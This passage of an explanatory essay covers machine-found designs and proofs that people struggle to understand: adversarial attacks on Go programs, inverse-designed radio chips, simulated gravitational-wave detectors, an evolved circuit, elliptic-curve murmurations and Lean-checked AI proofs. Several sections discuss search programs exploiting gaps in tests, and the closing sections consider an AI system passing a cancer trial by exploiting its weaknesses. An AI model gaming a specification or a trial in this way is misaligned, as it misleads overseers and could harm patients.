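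In this case, people could understand what the machine had found. Wang and colleagues report that human experts learned the attack and consistently beat superhuman programs with it, without a computer's help. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training. A second program's agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because both programs may share a flaw.

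The underlying weakness remained after adversarial training, the obvious repair. The team found it in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack.

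## Machine-designed devices whose layout looks arbitrary

Programs also search for hardware designs, and some of the designs they find look as arbitrary as the longest chess wins. Engineers who can't follow such a design can still test it rigorously by building the device and measuring it. How much a passed test proves depends on what they asked for and the conditions they tested.

### Designing backwards from the wanted behaviour

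An engineer usually starts from a familiar structure, works out how it will behave, and adjusts its dimensions. In *inverse design*, as *Advancing statistical learning and artificial intelligence in nanophotonics inverse design* describes it, the user provides the desired output and the machine finds the geometry. For a radio component, this might work as follows:

1. The engineer writes down the wanted behaviour, such as how much of a signal should get through at each frequency.
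2. The engineer turns this into a *cost*, a single number that grows as a design falls further short.
3. The program fills a grid at random, making each tile either metal or empty.
4. A simulator calculates how this layout would behave, and the program works out the cost.
5. The program changes some tiles, simulates again, and mostly keeps changes that lower the cost. It repeats this many times.

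If T(f) is the share of the signal that should get through at frequency f, and P(s, f) is the share that the simulator predicts for layout s, a simple cost is

cost(s) = Σ max(0, T(f) − P(s, f))²,

added up over the tested frequencies. The layout enters this formula only through its simulated behaviour. Two layouts that behave alike have the same cost, even if one is a neat spiral and the other looks like spilled ink.

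Many different layouts can meet the same target, as *Efficient Automatic Design of a 2D TMD FET* notes for transistors, and very few possible layouts are tidy. A grid of 18 × 18 tiles has 2^324 layouts, or about 3 × 10^97. Only 2^162 of them, about one in 6 × 10^48, have matching left and right halves. This shows why a search that ignores symmetry rarely produces a symmetrical layout, though the fraction doesn't give the odds of finding one, because good layouts are not spread evenly among all the others.

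Engineers can add a term that rewards familiar shapes to the objective the design software optimizes. *K-TRAIL* (2026) cites a 2026 conference paper on radio amplifiers with a "controllable architectural style from classical to non-intuitive", so at least one group treats readability as something designers can adjust.

### Wireless chips that look like QR codes

When a signal on a chip oscillates tens of billions of times per second, the shape of the metal it passes through strongly affects it. Radio engineers use shaped pieces of metal, called *passives*, to filter signals, combine them, or pass them between parts of a circuit with little reflection. They traditionally build passives from a small set of textbook parts.

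In 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton published a method in *Nature Communications* that lets a program place the metal instead. *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, by Karahan, Shao and Sengupta, takes a similar approach to antennas, dividing a surface into small pieces so that the program can form almost any shape. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* quotes Sengupta comparing one amplifier's layout to a QR code.

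Simulating a layout accurately is slow because it means calculating the electromagnetic fields throughout it, and a search has to try a great many layouts. The Princeton group therefore uses a neural network to predict the result, which can potentially be orders of magnitude faster than a full simulation, according to *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (2026).

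A network used as a fast substitute for simulation can also be wrong. Because the search looks for layouts with the best predicted performance, it may settle on ones whose performance the network overestimates, much as an attacker finds altered photographs that a classifier gets wrong. A full simulation of the final layout can catch such errors, and measuring the finished chip can also catch errors in the simulation.

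The group has built and measured chips. *Deep-learning-based inverse-designed millimeter-wave passives and power amplifiers* (2023) describes an amplifier that handles several gigabits per second, on one carrier frequency or on several at once. The title of another of the group's papers gives the amplifier's range as 30 to 94 GHz. According to Boing Boing's summary of an article by Sengupta, the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. This comparison comes from the designer, but other engineers could check it with ordinary laboratory equipment.

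In a Princeton news release reprinted by Wireless Design Online (2025), Sengupta says of the layouts, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." According to the release, the program produces some faulty designs, and people still have to oversee it. A measurement can show that a chip is faulty, but not which of its tiles to change.

### A language model that reads the pixels

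In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) looked for a way to repair such designs. They note that measurements of the fields close to one pixelated filter showed currents like those in two textbook parts, coupled lines and stubs. The layouts may therefore contain familiar parts that people don't recognise.

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, received each layout as a grid of text characters, along with a table of simulated values for simple shapes. Without a calculator or simulator, it had to describe the layout as an *equivalent circuit*, a diagram of standard components that should behave the same way, and predict how the layout would respond to signals.

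The model correctly identified which pieces of metal were connected in all 22 layouts, but its predictions were less reliable. One machine-designed layout has an impedance, or opposition to alternating current, of 2.2 + 6.2j ohms at 40 GHz. Here j is the imaginary unit, which engineers use to keep track of timing differences between voltage and current. The model predicted 6.3 + 9.3j. Engineers compare such values through the *reflection coefficient*

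Γ = (Z − 50) / (Z + 50),

where Z is the impedance and 50 ohms is a standard reference value. The size of Γ is 0 if none of the signal bounces back and 1 if all of it does. The true Γ is about −0.89 + 0.22j and the predicted one about −0.73 + 0.29j, so they are 0.17 apart. Someone who simply guessed 50 ohms would be off by 0.92.

| Layouts | Model's average error in Γ | Average error when guessing 50 ohms |
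|---|---|---|
| Eight machine-designed | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Five random | 0.15 | 0.83 |

The model made smaller errors on layouts with randomly placed tiles than on purposefully designed ones, so it did not depend on purposeful design. For all five layouts designed for 40 GHz, it predicted the wrong working frequency, between 55 and 90 GHz. Most of the error came from the equivalent circuits, not from the model's arithmetic. Its explanations can therefore sound reasonable and get every connection right but still be wrong about what the device does.

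They were still useful for repairs. Zhou and Sengupta gave the model seven designs that missed their specification, and let it run up to five simulations and change up to 12 tiles for each. It improved all seven and brought five within specification. The repairs were tested only in simulation, not on real chips. But they suggest that "humans cannot really understand them" reflects the tools engineers had at the time more than a permanent limit.

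### Gravitational-wave detectors that exist only in simulation

LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves in 2015, sends laser light down two arms 4 kilometres long and compares the light that returns. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton. Physicists have spent decades arranging the mirrors and *beam splitters*, which divide a beam in two, to make this change measurable.

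*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a program called Urania that searched for other arrangements of a detector's parts. *Physical Review X* published the work in April 2025, but the figures here are from the preprint. In simple layouts with one laser, three mirrors or beam splitters can be arranged in 225 ways, five in 59,759, and eight in more than a billion. Each arrangement also has adjustable distances, reflectivities and laser powers.

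A program can't easily move step by step between separate arrangements, so the team built one large adjustable arrangement that contains many others. It is a grid of cells, each with a beam splitter or a one-way optical device surrounded by four mirrors. A 3 × 3 grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers. Changing them can add or remove parts, because a mirror that lets all light through has no effect. Urania improved thousands of random starting points in small steps, then removed parts that made no difference. This took about 1.5 million hours of processor time. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) describes a neural network that replaces much of the slow simulation.

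The team compared the results with Voyager, a planned successor to today's LIGO. They first optimised more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each target, so that a new design could outperform it only through a better arrangement of components. Urania found more than 50 designs that outperformed the optimised Voyager.

| Target | Largest gain over optimised Voyager | Largest gain over original Voyager |
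|---|---|---|
| Broad range of frequencies | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Low frequencies, for early black holes | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Supernovae | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Neutron stars after merging | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

These are peak gains in sensitivity, and the average gain over the supernova frequencies is only 1.6 times. A detector that is k times as sensitive can detect the same event k times as far away, so it covers k³ times the volume of space. For neutron stars after merging, the average gain of 4.1 times would let it detect about 69 times as many events.

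Rana Adhikari gave a much smaller number in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. He said LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive "all along" if its builders had known what the program found. His figure is for the existing observatory, while the table compares designs for a future one in selected frequency ranges and leaves out thermal noise. All the gains are predictions, because nobody has built any of these detectors. *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones* reports that a few of them could become upgrades to existing observatories after successful testing.

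### What physicists could explain afterwards

Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the first outputs were "just a mess", without symmetry or beauty. The team had to find a way to simplify them, and then needed months to understand the simplified versions.

In most of the designs they examined, each arm is fed by a separate laser, whereas LIGO splits the light of a single laser between its arms. The broadband design uses two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager uses one 152-watt laser. The light passes through an additional 3-kilometre cavity before it reaches the detector. Light pushes on the mirrors, and this links fluctuations in its brightness to fluctuations in its timing. The cavity helps the detector use this link to cancel some of the noise. Russian physicists had worked out the theory decades earlier, but nobody had tried it in an experiment.

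The physicists could explain this trick with known physics once they knew where to look. They published similar explanations for two other designs, one for supernovae and one for neutron stars. Most of the collection has no detailed explanation, and Micah Hanks of The Debrief wrote that many of the tricks remained baffling.

Making a design readable can also remove much of its benefit. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a page by Adhikari's group, says that the simplified designs keep most of the improvement. But Krenn and colleagues halved the sensitivity of their neutron-star design to make it simpler. A detector with half the sensitivity covers one eighth of the volume of space, so if the loss applies across the whole frequency range, the design would detect about 9 times as many events as Voyager instead of 69.

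### Machine designs that people have built

An earlier program from Krenn's team designed an experiment for entanglement swapping, which links two particles that have never met. Physicists have had a standard way to do this since the 1990s, but the program proposed a simpler arrangement that looked nothing like it. Krenn told Quanta Magazine that he was "convinced that it must be wrong". His team then showed mathematically that it should work, and in December 2024 a group led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built it and confirmed the prediction. Experts sometimes misjudge strange chess moves in the same way, but here two independent checks could settle whether the design worked.

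Engineers have also built more practical devices. *Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface* describes three patterned surfaces that control radio waves, including an absorber whose performance the team confirmed by experiment. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* says that devices designed this way keep working well despite small manufacturing variations. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes radio chips with several metal layers, found by guided random search without a neural network or training data. USC says they are smaller and perform better than earlier single-layer ones. The last two sources are the universities' own announcements, which are weaker evidence than published measurements.

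### A circuit that evolved on one chip

Simulation errors can't explain every failure of a machine-designed device. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, tested each candidate circuit on a real chip rather than in simulation.

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. He used a *field-programmable gate array*, a chip containing a grid of small logic cells. The user sets the cells' functions and connections by loading a string of bits. Thompson's program loaded many strings onto the chip, measured how well each resulting circuit separated the tones, and made new strings from the better ones with small random changes.

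The task is difficult because a logic cell reacts within billionths of a second, while the 1 kHz tone repeats every thousandth of a second and the 10 kHz tone every ten-thousandth. A designer would normally add a clock to measure these longer times. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) recounts that, after thousands of generations, the program found a circuit that performed the task without a clock or external components.

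The circuit occupied a square of 10 × 10 cells. Holding a cell's output constant tests whether the circuit needs that cell. For many cells this made no difference, but for some it changed the circuit's behaviour even though no chain of connections led from them to the cells that produced the output. These cells look useless on a wiring diagram, but they probably acted through physical effects that the diagram omits, such as small disturbances in a shared power supply.

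The circuit also worked less well on other chips of the same type, and at temperatures outside the range in which it had evolved. Chips of the same type differ slightly in details such as the thickness of their metal tracks. Conventional digital designs tolerate these differences, but the evolved circuit relied on the details of its own chip. Thompson had tested every candidate on one chip in one laboratory, so the scoring didn't penalize this reliance.

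### What a passed test leaves open

An outcome test shows that a device meets the written specification under the tested conditions. It does not measure properties that nobody specified, and a search program may sacrifice those properties.

Suppose a company wants a shelf bracket that holds 20 kg and is as light as possible. The program finds three candidates:

| Bracket | Weight | Largest load from above | Largest sideways push, as a load |
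|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 g | 25 kg | 8 kg |
| B | 95 g | 22 kg | 5 kg |
| C | 70 g | 20 kg | 1 kg |

The program chooses bracket C, which passes the test with a 20 kg load but breaks when someone bumps into the shelf with a force equal to 3 kg. Nobody had specified that a bracket must survive a bump. If the company adds a requirement that the bracket withstand a sideways force equal to 4 kg, the program chooses B.

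The program produced a bracket that is weak sideways because it was minimising weight, and material that resists a sideways push adds weight. A person designing a bracket would probably copy a common shape, which survives bumps because earlier brackets that didn't are no longer sold. Familiar designs can therefore meet many requirements that nobody has written down, but a search that starts from random shapes lacks this protection.

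The detector search ran into this problem twice. Krenn and colleagues scored each design at 100 frequencies. When they used fewer, the program often found designs that were extremely sensitive at exactly the tested frequencies and useless as detectors. That gap was in the tested conditions, and spacing the frequencies more closely fixed it. The second gap was in the specification itself, which left out heat. After simplifying the designs, the team found that those with short cavities and 10-gram mirrors had unacceptable thermal noise, so they raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and ran the search again. The broadband design still needs better mirror coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies. Caltech Experimental Gravity lists other effects that the search leaves out, such as vibrations in the mirrors' suspensions, and these could change which design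 is best.

Engineers can make a test cover more by varying things that the specification doesn't mention. Krenn and colleagues randomly shifted all the parameters of three designs by up to about one part in a thousand, then readjusted the settings an operator could change. The designs lost sensitivity but were "not unreasonably sensitive" to the changes. In Thompson's case, scoring every candidate on several chips at several temperatures would have penalised circuits that relied on one chip's quirks.

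Such tests still depend on someone thinking of the right thing to vary. A table of chess endings covers every position, but nobody can test a device under every possible condition. Understanding a design is therefore useful even when the device passes its test. An engineer who can see that bracket C is thin from the side will think of pushing it sideways, and one who knows that a detector relies on 10-gram mirrors will ask about heat. If nobody can understand the layout, engineers may find the missing requirement only when the device fails.

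## Mathematical patterns and proofs produced by machines

A mathematical proof covers every case of the statement it proves, unlike a test of a device. Machines now write proofs, many of which are too long or obscure for people to follow. Machines have also helped mathematicians notice patterns that nobody had yet thought to prove. In one case, people could see the pattern themselves once someone had drawn the right graph.

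### Counting solutions on elliptic curves

An *elliptic curve* is a kind of cubic equation in two unknowns. Number theorists study its rational solutions, in which x and y are whole numbers or fractions. The curve y² + y = x³ − x has infinitely many, such as (2, 2) and (1/4, −5/8), while y² + y = x³ + x² + x has only (0, 0) and (0, −1). A curve's *rank* is 0 if it has finitely many rational solutions. Otherwise, the rank is a positive whole number that reflects the size of the set of solutions. The first curve has rank 1 and the second has rank 0. No known method is certain to find the rank of every curve.

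Remainders are easier to work with. Choose a prime number p, let x and y run from 0 to p − 1, and count the pairs for which both sides of the equation leave the same remainder after division by p. The number a_p is the difference between p and this count:

a_p = p − (number of solutions).

(Textbooks count one extra point "at infinity" and start from p + 1, which gives the same result.)

For p = 5, the left side, y² + y, leaves the remainders 0, 2, 1, 2 and 0 as y goes from 0 to 4. So if the right side leaves 0 or 2, two values of y match it. If it leaves 1, one value matches, and if it leaves 3 or 4, none do.

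| x | Remainder of x³ − x | Solutions | Remainder of x³ + x² + x | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | 7 | | 2 |

The rank-1 curve therefore has a₅ = 5 − 7 = −2, and the rank-0 curve has a₅ = 5 − 2 = 3. This fits a common expectation that curves of higher rank have more solutions, and so lower values of a_p. But the value at a single prime is weak evidence of a curve's rank. At p = 23, the rank-1 curve has the higher value, 2 compared with 0 for the rank-0 curve.

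### From a classifier to a wave

Experts had compiled large databases of these numbers and analysed them for years. *Murmurations*, by He, Lee and colleagues (2026), describes how a simple classifier led to a pattern the experts had missed.

The classifier received each curve as a list of its a_p values. For each possible rank, it multiplied the values by learned weights and added the results to get a score, then chose the rank with the best score. The team used 20,000 curves of each rank. The classifier distinguished rank 0 from rank 1 with a precision of 0.961, meaning that about 96% of the curves it assigned to a rank had that rank. Its precision was 0.999 for rank 1 against rank 2 and 0.975 for all three ranks together.

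This success meant that the lists differed systematically between ranks. To find out how, the researchers computed the centre of each group, which is simply the average list. They grouped curves by whether the rank was even or odd, and by *conductor*, a whole number that measures a curve's complexity. If S is such a group and |S| is the number of curves in it, the average at the prime p is

m(p) = (1/|S|) · Σ a_p(E), added up over all curves E in S.

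Curves that share the same a_p for every prime count as one. Here are some of the averages for conductors from 200 to 400:

| Prime p | Average a_p, even rank (256 curves) | Average a_p, odd rank (190 curves) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.72 | −1.10 |
| 13 | 0.77 | −2.26 |
| 29 | 0.04 | −0.97 |
| 41 | −0.81 | −0.11 |
| 53 | −1.48 | 1.51 |
| 67 | −1.65 | 0.32 |
| 83 | 0.03 | −0.19 |
| 97 | 0.70 | −1.79 |

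The values in both columns cross zero and then cross back. Because odd-rank curves tend to have extra solutions, number theorists would have expected the right-hand column to stay negative. With larger groups, the plotted points form two clear waves, which the researchers called *murmurations*, the word for swirling flocks of starlings.

The waves also keep their shape at different scales. The team plotted curves with conductors from 5,000 to 10,000, from 10,000 to 20,000, and from 20,000 to 40,000, and stretched the three graphs to the same width. The peaks and crossings lined up, although the three groups have no curves in common. A peak at the prime 500 in the first graph would appear near 1,000 in the second.

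### How far the graph closed the gap

A classifier can find order in a list of a_p values that a person cannot see by reading the list. People can see this order as a wave when they plot the average of a_p over many similar curves at each prime. Mathematicians had added up a_p over many primes for one curve, but had not plotted this average. According to He and colleagues, experts at a 2023 workshop remarked that mathematicians could have spotted these waves, called murmurations, in the data available in the 1950s.

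Averaging was necessary because individual curves vary too much to show the difference between the two averages in the table. For a single curve, a_p typically lies about √p from zero, which is about 7.3 at p = 53, while the two averages differ there by only 3. Averaging 190 curves reduces the scatter to about 7.3/√190, or 0.5, which is small enough for the difference to be visible.

For the same reason, the graph only partly closed the gap between people and the classifier. A viewer can now see how the two groups differ, but still can't tell a single curve's rank by looking at its list. That would require applying the classifier's weights, which is easy with a spreadsheet but not feasible by eye.

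The machine's contribution was also modest. One standard method, principal component analysis, showed the wave without being given any ranks. It looks for the weighted sum of a_p values that varies most from curve to curve, and the weights rose and fell in the same way as the wave. But more sophisticated tools mostly picked up the Mestre–Nagao sums, which number theorists already used to estimate rank. He and colleagues credit the discovery mainly to how people chose to represent and average the data.

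Seeing the wave gave mathematicians something precise to prove, though it didn't explain why the wave occurs. In 2025 Nina Zubrilina published a theorem in *Inventiones mathematicae* about murmurations of modular forms, a class of functions closely connected to elliptic curves. Other papers cover Dirichlet characters and Maass forms, which are also objects from number theory. According to He and colleagues, mathematicians are still investigating what the pattern means.

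### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians have traditionally accepted a proof when other experts have read it and found no mistake. This kind of review can fail when a proof is very long. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how Thomas Hales used hundreds of pages of reasoning and extensive computer calculations to prove the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. After years of work, the referees could not certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

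Language models have also made the traditional method less reliable. Weak mathematicians used to be recognizable because they wrote badly and stressed the wrong things. Terence Tao of UCLA, a Fields Medal winner, says in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that "AI has broken that signal", because its proofs look convincing whether they are right or wrong.

A *formal proof* avoids both problems, because a small program can check every step mechanically. Most of the recent machine-made ones are in *Lean*, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft from 2013. Lean treats a statement as a type of data and a proof as a program that must produce something of that type. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, where "even" means equal to k + k for some whole number k. The proof has four steps:

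1. Since m is even, there is a number a with m = a + a.
2. Since n is even, there is a number b with n = b + b.
3. Offer a + b as the k for m + n.
4. Show that (a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b), using the laws that allow reordering and regrouping in addition.

Lean's *kernel*, the small part that checks proofs, confirms that each step uses a permitted rule, that every fact the step relies on is an assumption or already proven, and that the last line matches the theorem exactly. If the author had written a + 2b in step 3, step 4 would fail and the kernel would reject the proof. The check is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the steps. As long as the kernel works properly, errors in the rest of Lean, including the tools that help people find proofs, cannot let a false proof through.

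The kernel could have a bug too. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages because two separately written programs are unlikely to have the same bug.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

The kernel establishes that a formal statement follows from the rules. People still have to decide whether that statement says what they meant.

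Take the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone writes it like this:

For every number N, there are two different primes p and q, both greater than N, with p − q ≤ 2.

The author meant p to be the larger prime but forgot to say so. For N = 110, the primes p = 113 and q = 127 satisfy the statement, because 113 − 127 = −14, which is no more than 2. Any N works in the same way if p is the smaller of two primes above N. The statement therefore follows from the fact that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved. Lean would correctly accept a proof of a few lines, but that proof would show nothing about twin primes. The statement should have been that for every N there is a prime p greater than N such that p + 2 is also prime.

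A person trying to prove the conjecture would probably be suspicious of such an easy proof. A search program has no criterion for rejecting a proof because it is easy, just as the bracket program in the previous section had none for rejecting the bracket that broke sideways.

People also need to check the definitions, since a familiar symbol can have an unfamiliar meaning. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 gives 0. The schoolbook rule a − b + b = a is false there, because 3 − 5 + 5 gives 5.

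People also have to judge whether a theorem is important, because Lean checks only whether its proof is correct. The theorem could be a trivial fact about two large numbers or the answer to a question that mathematicians have asked for a century.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians don't know whether the equations always have well-behaved solutions or can break down, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for an answer since 2000. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the problem. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the effort used a large swarm of AI agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars in computing.

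OpenAI published a 166-page paper with a Lean proof. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura says the proof has hundreds of thousands of lines. Members of the community also checked it with programs they had built themselves, and it passed. This is strong evidence that the formal statement follows from the rules. According to the magazine, mathematicians still disagree about whether the proof answers the original question.

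A more unexpected problem emerged in October, when a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the paper and the Lean proof don't correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a different solution from the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. The computer check therefore covers an argument that people haven't read instead of the one in the paper, so a reader who finds a gap in the paper can't assume that the Lean proof fills it.

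Mathematicians have learned little from either version so far, and the proof has been much harder to understand than to check. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that they believed the proof was technically correct but found the paper very hard to read. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said, "The paper is not written for humans", though he expects it to help the field after serious rewriting.

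Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. The dispute is about credit and does not affect whether the proof is correct.

### The release of 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says these were the results OpenAI considered significant enough to publish.

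About 42% of the main results in the AI mathematics manuscripts published by OpenAI had a formal proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers, and acknowledged that results without a formal proof might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after their release because of a wrong sign, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The mistake invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on a construction from it. Infobae, citing an article in The Conversation, reports that authors later corrected other papers whose flaws had invalidated their conclusions.

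Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs without a Lean version. If the 42% applies to the 372 groups, about 216 of them had no formal proof at first. Even if only 5% of these were wrong, about 11 results would be false, and nobody could tell from the writing which ones. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. That list would show how often the model succeeds, though not which proofs are wrong.

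Reports disagree about whether OpenAI's new advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says it had, while International Business Times says the group had not endorsed them. The second account fits better with the group's role, which Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* describes as advising AI companies on how to present and release results. Checking hundreds of proofs in a few weeks would have been a very different task.

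Opinions about the papers' quality vary. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than earlier AI papers had. Michael Douglas of Harvard said that a new era had begun for mathematics. In The Conversation's *"Matematicalipse"?*, Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He could not understand the paper and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. He faces a comprehension gap and, unless the result comes with a formal proof, a checking gap as well.

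Formal versions of the remaining proofs may arrive quickly, because OpenAI has promised to add more and machines have become much faster at writing them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had planned a five-year project to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but according to de Moura, AI did the work in 11 days.

### What had been checked by the end of November

OpenAI announced three more results on October 26. One extends the Kakeya conjecture to all dimensions. The conjecture concerns how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction. Another is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow any algorithm for certain logic puzzles must be. According to Inc. Russia, the three complexity theorists coordinating its review include Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999.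 OpenAI is withholding the third proof, which concerns the equations behind particle physics, until a committee of five physicists is convinced it is correct.

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of its model Claude. He published about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. Someone who read one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need about eight years to read them all. A day later, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean said it had run the code through Lean's checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

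| Claim | What is public | Reported state of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, September 8 | 166-page paper and Lean proof | Independent checkers accept the Lean proof, which doesn't match the paper |
| 372 groups of results, October 6 | 722 manuscripts, about 42% of main results in Lean | OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts; others needed corrections; outside review is incomplete |
| Kakeya conjecture, October 26 | Manuscript | Open to outside experts |
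| Exponential Time Hypothesis, October 26 | Manuscript and Lean proof | Three specialists are coordinating the review |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, October 26 | No proof (1,147 pages withheld) | Five physicists are examining it |
| Riemann Hypothesis, November 20 | About 17 million lines of Lean | Lean's developers have full confidence in it |

The longest proof in the table may be one of the easier ones for people to check. The Riemann Hypothesis can be stated in one sentence: every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from a known series of "trivial" ones, has real part ½. A specialist can check that the last theorem in the file matches this statement, and that the file defines the zeta function correctly and adds no extra assumptions. The lines that cover these points are a tiny part of the 17 million, and there would be no more of them if the proof were ten times as long. A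 statement about fluids needs more definitions, such as what counts as a smooth flow, so there are more places where the formal version could differ from the intended one.

One formal proof can also settle a claim from another source. The October release included a result that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This weaker statement is true if the Riemann Hypothesis is true. The October manuscript's argument could still be invalid, though, and could mislead anyone who reused it elsewhere.

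### Terence Tao's cancer treatment

Even mathematicians who trust the formal proofs disagree about what they have gained. In the slides for *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), a public lecture given at Caltech on October 9, Tao says that mathematics developed in an era of *proof scarcity*. Solving an open problem was hard and usually required a person to develop new expertise, so the number of solved problems was a good measure of progress. Machines have brought *proof abundance*, in which someone without special expertise can sometimes obtain a solution. Tao thinks the number of solved problems is no longer a good measure, and that pursuing solutions alone is now "actively harmful" to the long-term health of the subject. In the accompanying blog post, he writes that he wants AI tools to support the mathematical community and its understanding instead.

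The particle physicist Gambhir (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Why are we even doing all this?*, a satirical guest post on Tao's blog. He describes the October release as a list of barely readable facts that might be true and that nobody can understand.

Tao also offered a thought experiment, summarised in Hullman's *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (2026). An AI system produces a cancer treatment that has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a phase 3 trial, the large comparison with existing care that usually precedes approval. No person understands how the system found it. Tao asks how comfortable people would be taking the treatment.

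In *Terrence Tao does not understand cancer medicine*, the oncologist Vinay Prasad replied that every cancer patient would want it. Doctors already use drugs that nobody fully understands. They still debate how docetaxel works in prostate cancer, no theory explains which cancers respond to ibrutinib, and nobody knows how the anaesthetic sevoflurane makes people unconscious. Patients often accept treatments backed by much weaker evidence than a successful phase 3 trial.

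This is a good answer if the question is whether patients need an explanation, because a randomised trial tests outcomes and doesn't require one. But Hullman thinks Tao was asking whether the system might have passed by exploiting a weakness in the trial. The certificate wouldn't protect against that, because a formal proof about a treatment can only cover a mathematical model of the body, and the model may be wrong.

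In a second post, *Can AI 'hack' a cancer clinical trial*, Prasad agrees that this could happen. One of his examples involves trials that measure the time until a tumour grows or the patient dies. Suppose 100 patients get a useless drug, another 100 get standard care, and the tumour grows within a year in 50 patients in each group. Because of side effects, 20 of the 50 patients whose tumours grow on the drug feel too ill to attend the scan that would have shown the growth. If the analysis excludes these 20, the useless drug appears to help, because tumours grew in 30 of the remaining 80 patients, or 37.5%, compared with 50% under standard care.

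Measuring how long all the original patients live removes this flaw, though Prasad notes that a poor comparison treatment or poor care after the trial can also create a false benefit. He argues that drug companies already run trials with such weaknesses, so AI adds nothing new, and that most patients would accept the risk anyway. But if people can already get an ineffective drug through a trial, passing one is weaker evidence than he assumed in his original answer, and a program that searches for any treatment likely to pass could find such weaknesses more often.

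### What understanding adds to a verified result

Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, thinks that defenders of understanding have argued for it badly. If they describe it as a pleasant state of mind in addition to the answer, anyone who has to choose between them will take the answer. She argues that understanding matters most when something goes wrong, because someone then has to explain what a claim rests on and respond to challenges. If the people who wrote a paper can't explain its claims, there is nobody to consult when those claims fail.

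The October withdrawals partly support Hullman's argument. Experts had to follow the proof well enough to notice a wrong sign, and someone had to work out that two other manuscripts depended on it. Formal proofs in Lean would have exposed both problems automatically, because Lean rejects an invalid step and everything that relies on it. Hullman accepts that mathematics is unusual in letting people separate correctness from understanding so cleanly. Her argument is therefore stronger for medicine, and for the 58% of main results without formal proofs, than for a formally proved theorem whose statement people have checked carefully.

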